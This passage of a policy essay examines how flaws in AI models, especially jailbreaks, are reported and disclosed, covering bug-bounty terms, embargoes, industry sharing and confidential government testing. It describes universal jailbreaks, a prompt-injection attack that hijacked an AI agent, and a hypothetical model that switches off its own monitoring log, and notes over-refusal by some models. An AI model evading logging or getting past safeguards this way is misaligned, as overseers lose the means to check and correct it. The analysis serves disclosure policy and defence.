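Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, with the details a developer needs to reproduce the problem and judge its urgency. They would also follow rules of conduct that require them to avoid harming users, protect people's privacy and report responsibly. Flaws would include problems that involve no attacker, such as a racial bias in medical imaging.

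Developers would promise not to sue or ban researchers who kept to those rules, a protection known as a safe harbour. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that none of seven leading developers had policies that offered comprehensive protection of this kind. Companies' terms forbade researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to national security, and companies had sometimes suspended people who reported flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour. Partner testers have less need of a safe harbour because the developer has invited them, but an outsider who wants to check their results on the public model may need it badly.

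The third part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw and keep a public record of what they did about it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that organisations could subscribe to reports by label. Meta might subscribe to reports labelled "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency to reports on cybersecurity.

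Some of the same researchers have since built a tool for this. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. The forms had between 7 and 53 boxes. Developers complained that most forms didn't collect basic facts, such as which version of a model had failed and whether the user had reached it through a website or another company's product. The researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when rival models could plausibly have the same weakness.

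Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe the reporting tool they built in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Its form has six required questions and up to 30 in all. A researcher fills it in once and can then send the report to several developers, security agencies and public databases. The tool does not store reports centrally, because a collection of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers. It also warns people not to submit sexual images of children as evidence, since possessing them may be a crime even for someone reporting the model that made them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through the tool when it launched in July 2026.

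### What developers have adopted

By August 2026, developers had adopted only parts of the proposal, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests unreleased models for developers. Both have an interest in better terms for testers, but they also know the current terms firsthand.

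Anthropic has come closest to this approach, though only for jailbreaks that unlock the hacking skills of its Fable 5 model. Its programme for reporting them is open to anyone, requires no NDA and doesn't pay. Participants may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness, and they may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. This gives Anthropic more say over the date than Project Zero gives a software maker. Anthropic set up the programme after a dispute with the US government over a reported Fable 5 jailbreak.

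Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounty programs covering biological, chemical and nuclear weapons risks, and researchers must apply to join. Anthropic forbids participants to reveal a jailbreak without its consent, even after the company has fixed it. By then the usual reason for secrecy has largely gone, and continued secrecy mostly protects the company's reputation.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak method or track a response. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical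 weapon, he received only an automated reply.

Companies may stay silent because they are disorganised, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also plays a part. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew about the danger, which could later help somebody sue it for negligence. If Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right, polite requests to open a reporting channel will not achieve much, because companies are legally safer if they don't know about the dangers.

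### Where model flaws differ from software flaws

Flaws in a model's refusals are harder to fix than flaws in software, which a programmer can often close for good by adding a missing check. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that a model learns only an approximate boundary between requests it should answer and requests it should refuse. More training sharpens the boundary but leaves gaps. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that red-teamers had spent more than 1,700 hours on its newest defences without finding a universal jailbreak. In April UK AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Tighter safeguards can also block harmless requests, a drawback Anthropic accepted when it released Fable 5 with very cautious filters.

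Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. In software security, Project Zero applies its 90-day deadline even to hardware, whose makers can find it extremely difficult to fix flaws in time. So the lack of a perfect patch is a weak reason to have no deadline.

How easily a flaw can be exploited affects what a finder should publish when the deadline passes. Project Zero argues that releasing details of an unfixed flaw barely helps attackers, because its reports usually describe one link in a longer chain and a working attack takes much more skill and effort. That argument applies poorly to jailbreaks, which may be no more than a passage of text that anyone can paste. Publishing the exact wording of an unfixed biology jailbreak would be reckless. The finder could still announce that the jailbreak exists, what kind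 of request it gets the model to answer and how long the developer has known about it, much as Project Zero now does in its early notices. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

One jailbreak may also work on several developers' models. Software has the same problem when many products share a component, and CERT/CC has long experience of contacting all the affected makers. But those cases tend to be slow (Spectre and Meltdown took 216 days), and each additional company told about a flaw may leak it. Project Zero normally refuses to tell third parties, partly for that reason. The obstacle peculiar to AI is that a researcher who reports a jailbreak through OpenAI's or Anthropic's weapons bounty cannot be sure that the NDA permits warning anyone else. The jailbreaks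 that work on the most models may therefore be reported to only one of the developers that need to fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to explicitly allow such warnings and to let researchers notify governments too.

Testers and developers disagree more about how serious a flaw is in AI than in software. Google reports that Project Zero and software makers rarely disagree about severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe AI developers that grade jailbreaks by their own unpublished rules, so one company may treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another barely cares about it. FAR.AI has found that developers listen to its findings but dispute how serious they are. Severity is hard to judge partly because a jailbreak can be bad in several ways. CNAS proposes judging how many kinds of request it works on, whether it keeps working in long conversations and multi-step tasks, how dangerous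 the resulting answers are, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. A chemist may have to read the answers to judge how dangerous they are.

Advocates of deadlines can reply that the developer and the finder needn't agree on how serious a flaw is, because a developer that calls a jailbreak trivial has little ground for objecting to its publication. This works well for minor flaws, but if the developer has underestimated the danger, publication could harm the public. An outside expert ought therefore to check before the finder publishes any working details. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose published grading rules and a right of appeal to an independent expert. Anthropic has begun work with other companies on a shared scale for rating cyber jailbreaks.

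The fourth difference matters most for partner testing. Software deadlines exist because customers are at risk while a maker delays. An unreleased model has no public users, so the developer can protect future users completely by postponing the launch. It can do that without a tester threatening publicity, and a fixed number of days may fit the situation poorly. In the earlier example, a tester receives a checkpoint on 1 March 2027 and finds that the model switches off its log. If the tester reports the problem that day, CERT/CC's rule would lead to publication on 15 April, about two weeks before the planned release on 1 May. Project Zero's rule would let the developer keep the problem quiet until 30 May, four weeks after customers had started using a version of the model.

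The main proposals do little to resolve this, because they mainly address models already in use. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI for deployed systems, and the independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would accept reports only after release. For partner testing, a contract could make the launch the deadline. The tester could then publish its conclusions on release day, and the developer could ask for more time only to protect details that would help an attacker. A developer that needed longer to fix a problem could delay the launch.

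A clause that ends confidentiality at launch would leave a gap if the developer never released the model but kept using it internally. The findings could then stay secret indefinitely, even though employees, early customers and anyone whose systems the model could reach might still be at risk. To cover this case, a tester would also need a fixed deadline, counted from the day it reported its findings.

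## The view that a closed circle of companies should be told first

A publication deadline leaves open who should hear about a flaw beforehand. If only the maker can do anything about it, nobody else needs to know. But if the flaw affects dozens of products, other companies need time to prepare their own fixes. Security engineers often tell a vetted group under embargo, so its members can act before attackers learn of the problem. Several AI developers have set up similar circles since 2025.

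### Who needs an early warning

Announcing a flaw before anyone can defend against it mainly helps attackers. Manion (2018) made this point to the US Senate on behalf of CERT/CC in *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* and explained who should be told early. The makers of the flawed part come first, because they can fix it, followed by companies that build the part into their own products. In rare cases, the operators of major online services or critical infrastructure also need a warning. Telling more companies improves preparation but reduces secrecy, so whoever draws up the list has to weigh the two.

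The free operating system Linux depends on such a circle. Many organisations package Linux for their own users in versions called distributions, and a flaw in the shared code leaves each distribution exposed until its organisation ships an update. The organisations' security staff get early warnings through a private mailing list, linux-distros, under rules set out in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*.

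To join the list, a distribution must have users outside its own organisation and at least a year's record of releasing security fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public. Early warning would do little for the users of a distribution that takes months to act. A current member or a long-standing participant in a related public list must vouch for the applicant, and members discuss each application in public.

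An embargo can last at most 14 days, and preferably fewer than seven. Until it ends, members may use a report only to fix the flaw for their users or, in extreme cases, to protect the infrastructure those users depend on. They may not tell customers or colleagues in other departments, or ship a fix, even an unexplained one. Anyone who leaks information must tell the list at once and investigate. When the embargo ends, the person who reported the flaw must publish enough detail for people outside the list to fix it too, though working attack code can be published later.

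Most embargoes stay within the limit. Openwall (2026) recorded 139 reports between January and October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.7 days. The longest lasted almost 58 days, but the notice that ended it called the original report "AI slop", so the delay probably did little harm. The delay in disclosing a flaw in Linux's own encryption code is more worrying. The list received the report on 18 March with a planned publication date of 31 March, but the public notice appeared only on 7 May.

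### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in processor design that let attackers read other programs' memory, including passwords and encryption keys. They were much harder to keep within a small group because chip makers, operating system developers and cloud companies all had to work on fixes. Google's Project Zero set the embargo after consulting the companies and extended it beyond its usual 90 days because the fixes were complex, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*.

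The news spread slowly. Most of the dates below come from *Kernel hacking behind closed doors* (Gleixner, 2019), an account by a developer who helps maintain the kernel, the core of Linux.

| Date | Who heard |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Intel, AMD and ARM |
| August 2017 | Microsoft, Apple and others |
| September 2017 | Red Hat, SUSE and other Linux companies |
| October 2017 | Some kernel maintainers, who heard about part of Meltdown |
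| Late December 2017 | Kernel maintainers, about Spectre; developers of the BSD family of operating systems |
| 3 January 2018 | The public, six days before the planned date |

Intel used a separate team for each Linux company and did not let the companies talk to one another. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, told eWeek that he and his colleagues had heard only rumours by 25 October. The rumours reached them because another large operating system company had pressed Intel to speak to the kernel developers.

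Many organisations were not told about the CPU bugs before the news broke. One was Joyent, a cloud company owned by Samsung, whose chief technology officer said larger competitors had a "six-month head start", according to The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018). Intel replied that it had planned to brief more organisations, including the US government, but the news broke too soon. IBM was the only company that told the Senate it had contacted the government before publication, according to MeriTalk, and no company asked CERT/CC to help.

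The secret of Meltdown and Spectre came out partly because the fixes were visible. Linux's developers were merging patches that slowed the system down, and outsiders noticed that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, was not objecting as he normally would. Edge (2018), in *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities*, reported this from a panel of developers held three weeks after the flaws were made public. Katie McLaughlin, who worked for a small cloud provider, told the panel that her company had heard nothing beforehand. It had to switch off many functions, so customers' sites could be read but not updated.

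Kees Cook, a Google engineer who had been in the circle, defended the embargo at the same panel. He pointed out that it had held for about six months, and that users would have waited months for any fix if the news had broken in July. Manion also thought the process "reasonably successful", but said the companies had given too much priority to preventing a leak. CERT/CC would have told more people and accepted the added risk.

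The evidence favours Manion. Gleixner recalled that when the embargo ended, developers had three competing sets of Spectre patches, all of them broken. One early Windows update for Meltdown let any user read protected memory, which it was supposed to prevent. The flaws were difficult and some mistakes were probably inevitable, but engineers will make more of them if they cannot discuss their work with each other.

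Kernel developers later agreed with the hardware companies on a new process that would give full information to everyone working on a flaw. The developers could not sensibly sign NDAs, because the kernel community is not a legal body, so they pledged to keep the embargo instead. Anyone who broke the pledge would lose access to that case and to future ones. Manion also concluded that a wider circle needs a shorter embargo, because a large group cannot keep a secret for long and its members finish their fixes at different speeds.

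### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give chosen defenders early or special access to models that are good at finding software flaws. Both companies are sharing a tool as well as information.

Anthropic began Glasswing in April 2026 because its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit flaws that people had missed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the launch partners. The company offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. It disclosed the model's hacking ability in a public system card that included the test results.

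In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so defenders had limited time to prepare. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and were sharing information and methods with one another. After the May change to their confidentiality terms, they could also share findings outside the programme.

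Anthropic mostly published totals and selected examples, and promised much more detail once users had widely installed the patches. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check. Secrecy about an unpatched flaw is reasonable, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the programme is working. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, so many maintainers outside the circle at least learned of the flaws in their own software.

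OpenAI has admitted more people. By May 2026, its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, on which Daybreak draws, included hundreds of organisations and thousands of individuals. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software* lists security firms, large banks, CAISI and UK AISI among these organisations.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* describes two levels of Daybreak. Blue offers OpenAI's mainline models for ordinary defensive work, while Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive jobs. Applicants must supply extra identifying information. The restrictions matter because the specialised models refuse much less. CyberScoop reported that, on one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

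Partners can also build OpenAI's models into security products they sell. A firm that uses such a product on a client's network will usually learn of a flaw at the same time as the client, and other owners of the same software then depend on one of them to report it. OpenAI has a separate scheme, Patch the Planet, to help open-source projects fix the flaws that are found. More than 30 projects had joined, including Python and the data-transfer tool cURL, according to ITPro.

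### Sharing among AI developers

When a flaw is in the model itself, the companies that most need a warning are other developers whose models may share it. A bank can patch its own software, but it cannot retrain Claude or GPT to resist a jailbreak.

The Frontier Model Forum set up a channel for this in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricted it to member firms, which are now Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share three kinds of information:

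- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, such as people trying to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons, hacking and autonomous action.

Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as testing a model, improving its safeguards or creating training data to close a known safety gap. Using a rival's report to make a product more attractive would fall outside the list, though it may be hard to prove what prompted an improvement.

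Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements, but it has not said how many reports members shared or how quickly anyone acted on them. It does not appear to have published the agreement. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence of developers passing flaw reports to competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the Forum's account, though both could be true if the sharing is rare or well hidden.

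In the earlier example of a model that switches off its log, OpenAI could probably warn the other five members, since the agreement covers dangerous autonomous behaviour. But sharing is voluntary, and the tester could not use the channel because it is not a member. Customers would hear nothing, although they could protect themselves by keeping the log somewhere the model could not reach. The linux-distros rules require publication within weeks, whereas the Forum has announced no deadline for members to tell anyone else.

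The Forum is also wary of telling regulators. It argues that companies will share less if joining an exchange exposes them to reporting duties, so it wants sharing kept separate from those duties. It is exploring ways to share with governments and plans to admit other developers. Admitting them would help because a jailbreak that works on all six members' models may also work on models from non-members, such as SpaceXAI or Chinese companies.

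OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more open approach in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

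These models were already on sale, so neither company had to show a rival an unreleased product. The companies still clashed over competition. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic later cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking Anthropic's ban on using Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the dispute had nothing to do with the joint tests. Any longer arrangement would need terms that distinguish testing a rival's model from copying its strengths.

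### Embargoes that end on launch day

Journalists and evaluators often agree to a different kind of embargo, in which the developer gives them a briefing or early access to a model and they publish nothing until the launch. The wait gives them time to check their work and lets the developer control when the news appears. Nobody needs the time to build a defence, so the security argument for secrecy is much weaker, unless the results include something dangerous such as a working jailbreak.

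FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how such an agreement can mislead people even when everyone keeps to it. When the research organisation Epoch AI announced the set in November 2024, it did not say that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support the same day in a revised version of its paper.

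Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems were angry. A contractor complained on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 that contributors had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, which made some readers doubt the o3 score.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He accepted that this had been a mistake and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping some back for an independent check. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development and had downloaded the problems only after finalizing the training data.

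There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but the model, the problem set and the computing power all differed from those in OpenAI's test. The embargo did harm because it kept contributors from considering OpenAI's involvement when they decided whether to help, and early readers from considering it when they judged the benchmark. An embargo until launch day can reasonably cover a score, but it should not cover who paid for the test.

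### What members gain

Early warning gives members of a closed circle a commercial advantage as well as safety. During the Meltdown panel, Jessie Frazelle of Microsoft described an "exclusive club" whose boundaries nobody outside understood, and the moderator, Jonathan Corbet, worried that only the largest cloud providers would get warnings. In January 2018, a customer choosing between Joyent and a larger rival that had been warned had good reason to prefer the rival.

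The AI programmes create similar advantages. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both Glasswing launch partners, sell security services, so early access to Mythos could improve their products as well as their own defences. Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic in AI, so they could study a rival's best model before most customers could use it.

Telling a closed circle first can also help outsiders. When Microsoft fixes Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people outside Glasswing. That is why linux-distros admits only organisations with users beyond their own staff. Anthropic similarly chose many of its newer partners because they maintain software that others rely on. Banks fit this test less well, since fixing a bank's systems mostly protects its own customers. Quartz (2026) reported that some banks with access to Mythos shared findings with smaller regional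 and community banks. The smaller banks still had to wait for someone in the programme to tell them.

Late notice can do harm even after a fix exists, because hospitals and factories may need weeks to test an update before they can safely install it. After Spectre and Meltdown, the chairmen of two congressional committees warned that such delays could significantly increase the risk (Senate Commerce Committee, *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, 2018). A fair circle would therefore publish its entry rules, as linux-distros does, and include some organisations that can warn people without a large supplier to look after them.

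### Competition law

Rivals who exchange information may also use it to compete less. US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanges about prices, output or future plans can be evidence of such an agreement. The wording of a jailbreak reveals little about any of these. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission considered similar exchanges in their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (2014) and said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

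Test scores for an unreleased model are riskier to share, because a rival can learn from them how strong the next product will be and perhaps when it will arrive. A go-between can help, as METR did with its joint report on four developers' internal models. Developers would face the greatest legal danger if they used a shared finding to agree on a delay. Each company may decide for itself that a flaw is too serious to launch with, but a joint decision to hold back products looks much more like cartel behavior.

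A lawsuit in September 2026 challenged that second kind of conduct. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The suit concerned a slowdown, not the exchange of safety findings, so it is weak evidence that the Forum's channel is unlawful. It could still make company lawyers more cautious about what their colleagues tell rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

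Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance may be enough for sharing safety findings. Regulators could confirm that developers may exchange jailbreaks and evidence of dangerous behaviour, as long as each company decides separately when to launch.

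## The view that governments should hear first and in confidence

Companies that hear of a flaw early can fix their own products, but they often cannot judge how dangerous a finding is. A tester may need classified knowledge to decide whether a model's chemistry advice would help a weapons maker, or whether its hacking would work against a military network. Supporters of this view want government testers to examine the most capable models before anyone else outside the developer. The testers would keep their findings confidential, at least until the government had protected its own systems.

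### What only governments know

A university biologist can check whether a model's answer is accurate, but would find it harder to tell whether it supplies a step that past weapons programmes struggled with, because states keep those struggles secret. A tester without a security clearance might publish such a step without recognising its significance.

Governments can use experts with security clearances. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes agreements that support testing in classified settings. Specialists from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Governments can also give developers secret knowledge in a usable form. In 2025, for example, the US National Nuclear Security Administration helped Anthropic build a filter that separates dangerous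 questions about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy or medicine.

Governments also want time to fix their own software before a model goes on sale, because a model that is good at finding software flaws will probably find some in the systems that run tax offices and warships. A senior US official gave roughly this reason in September 2026 for wanting to review new models before foreign partners did, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

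Both arguments apply to some findings much better than to others. Secret information gives officials no obvious advantage in judging whether a model lies about its mistakes, and METR and Apollo Research probably understand such behaviour better than most officials. The argument about time justifies delaying disclosure to others only until the government has patched its systems.

### The American testing agreements

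CAISI announced its first agreements with developers in August 2024. These memoranda of understanding gave it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. CAISI planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on safety improvements. MeriTalk reported that the Trump administration has since renegotiated the agreements to reflect its own priorities.

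On 5 May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

CAISI concentrates on national security risks, such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. Developers frequently give it versions of a model with weaker safeguards or none. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

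In return, the developer gets feedback, which it may use to improve its product. NIST does not appear to have published the agreements, so outsiders cannot tell how long CAISI must keep a developer's secrets, whether the developer may publish CAISI's results, or which other agencies may receive them. Some findings clearly reach people outside CAISI, because evaluators from other parts of government take part in the tests. A company that agrees to be tested by CAISI may therefore also be informing the intelligence agencies.

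The agency has since changed its name again. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change probably resulted from a 29 September order, described in Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. The older name, CAISI, is still easier to follow because the agreements use it. PBS News also reported that the agency's officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the agency's independence.

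Neither developers nor other agencies have a legal duty to act on CAISI's advice, although Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

### Flaws that government testers reported in 2025

The best evidence for confidential government testing comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer and use websites for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the model could have controlled the agent's computer and impersonated the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

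UK AISI focused on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It sent the company more than a dozen reports about ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and some of them led OpenAI to change its engineering or adjust its filters. The two institutes also attacked Anthropic's filters. They found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges well enough to escape detection, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards rather than patching only that jailbreak.

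The companies chose which results to describe, so these examples are probably among the successes. They also look more like cases of ordinary coordinated disclosure than of a rule that governments hear first. They worked partly because neither institute had an obvious reason to keep the flaws for itself.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave the leading role to agencies with more mixed motives. Section 3, which covers unreleased models, does not mention CAISI.

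Section 3(a) calls for a classified process to measure the hacking ability of AI models. The Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA) share the job. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after consulting White House advisers, the cybersecurity agency and, where appropriate, other military officials.

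The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stressed that this leaves the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The order gives NIST's director a consulting role in designing the process, but does not list NIST among those the NSA must consult about the decision.

The threshold concerns only cyber capability. A model that could guide someone through making a nerve agent but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it, although CAISI might still test that model under its own agreement with the developer.

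The officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Section 3 makes no other provision for findings to leave the government and sets no deadline for sharing them. It is also unclear who decides what is appropriate. The order's next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, and the phrase most naturally refers to whether a model is covered. But in a letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) read the order as also letting the director decide when to share assessments. On either reading, a developer might learn that its model is covered without learning what the testers got it to do.

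Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with the government. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026).

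The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose a developer wants banks and power companies to have a model on 15 April and everyone else to have it on 1 May. The government could have it from 16 March. If METR and UK AISI count as trusted partners, a developer that gave the government the full 30 days could not let them start testing until 15 April, about two weeks before the public launch.

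The order does not specify whether outside evaluators count as partners. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that is suing for the framework, describes the government's access as exclusive, a word the order does not use. A developer could argue that evaluators who work on its own safety tests are not partners in this sense.

The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The restriction on use may matter most, because it could stop an agency from running the model against foreign networks. But the order leaves the content of all these requirements to the framework. A company whose secrets leaked could not sue under the order, because its last section rules out any enforceable rights. The company would have to rely on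 other laws or on its own agreement with the government.

Under Section 3(c) of Trump's order, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a developer may refuse to take part. Ten days after he signed it, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, which gave companies deciding whether to volunteer good reason to wonder what would happen if they refused.

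The order also does not release private testers from their contracts. In the earlier example of the model that switches off its log, officials would learn of the problem only if OpenAI told them or their own staff noticed it, and staff testing for hacking ability might never look for it.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026 but did not release it. An official told Axios that the text being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft.

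On 4 August officials briefed invited companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. They did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, Axios later reported, so even the companies involved have had to rely largely on memory. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to reporters for articles such as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

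| Question | Executive Order 14409 | Framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks; neither term has a clear definition |
| What about open models? | No exemption | Excluded |
| Who reviews them? | The federal government; the NSA's director decides which are covered | Officials from several parts of the administration |
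| How must the government protect them? | "Appropriate" requirements | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Who are the trusted partners? | The developer and the government choose them together | Not disclosed |

One person familiar with the framework told Axios that the government was essentially telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they made one. This may work for OpenAI, which can call the White House, but a smaller company that did not attend the briefing has much less guidance about whether its model counts.

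Nolan reads the limits on employees as applying to the developer's own staff, who often use a new model in their work for months before customers see it. Pausing this use would reduce the danger from it while officials examined the model, but the developer might lose up to a month of work. Some companies might decline to volunteer for that reason.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. The results then apply to the product customers will use, but the developer has little time to change it if the tests go badly, as METR's test of GPT-5 showed.

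Critics objected to the secrecy for different reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, saw the beginnings of a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wanted a civilian agency to do the work so that the public could see and question it.

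Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some industry figures feared companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. In September more than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

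The administration has offered only a partial defence. It argued that some aspects of the evaluations needed to stay secret and that national security tests could involve classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* (2026). That is a good reason to hide test questions and many of the answers, and the order already classifies the benchmark. But it does little to justify hiding who reviews a model, how long they may take or what they owe the developer. An attacker would learn little from these rules, and companies need them to decide whether to submit a model.

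There is little public evidence of how the framework has worked since. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported.

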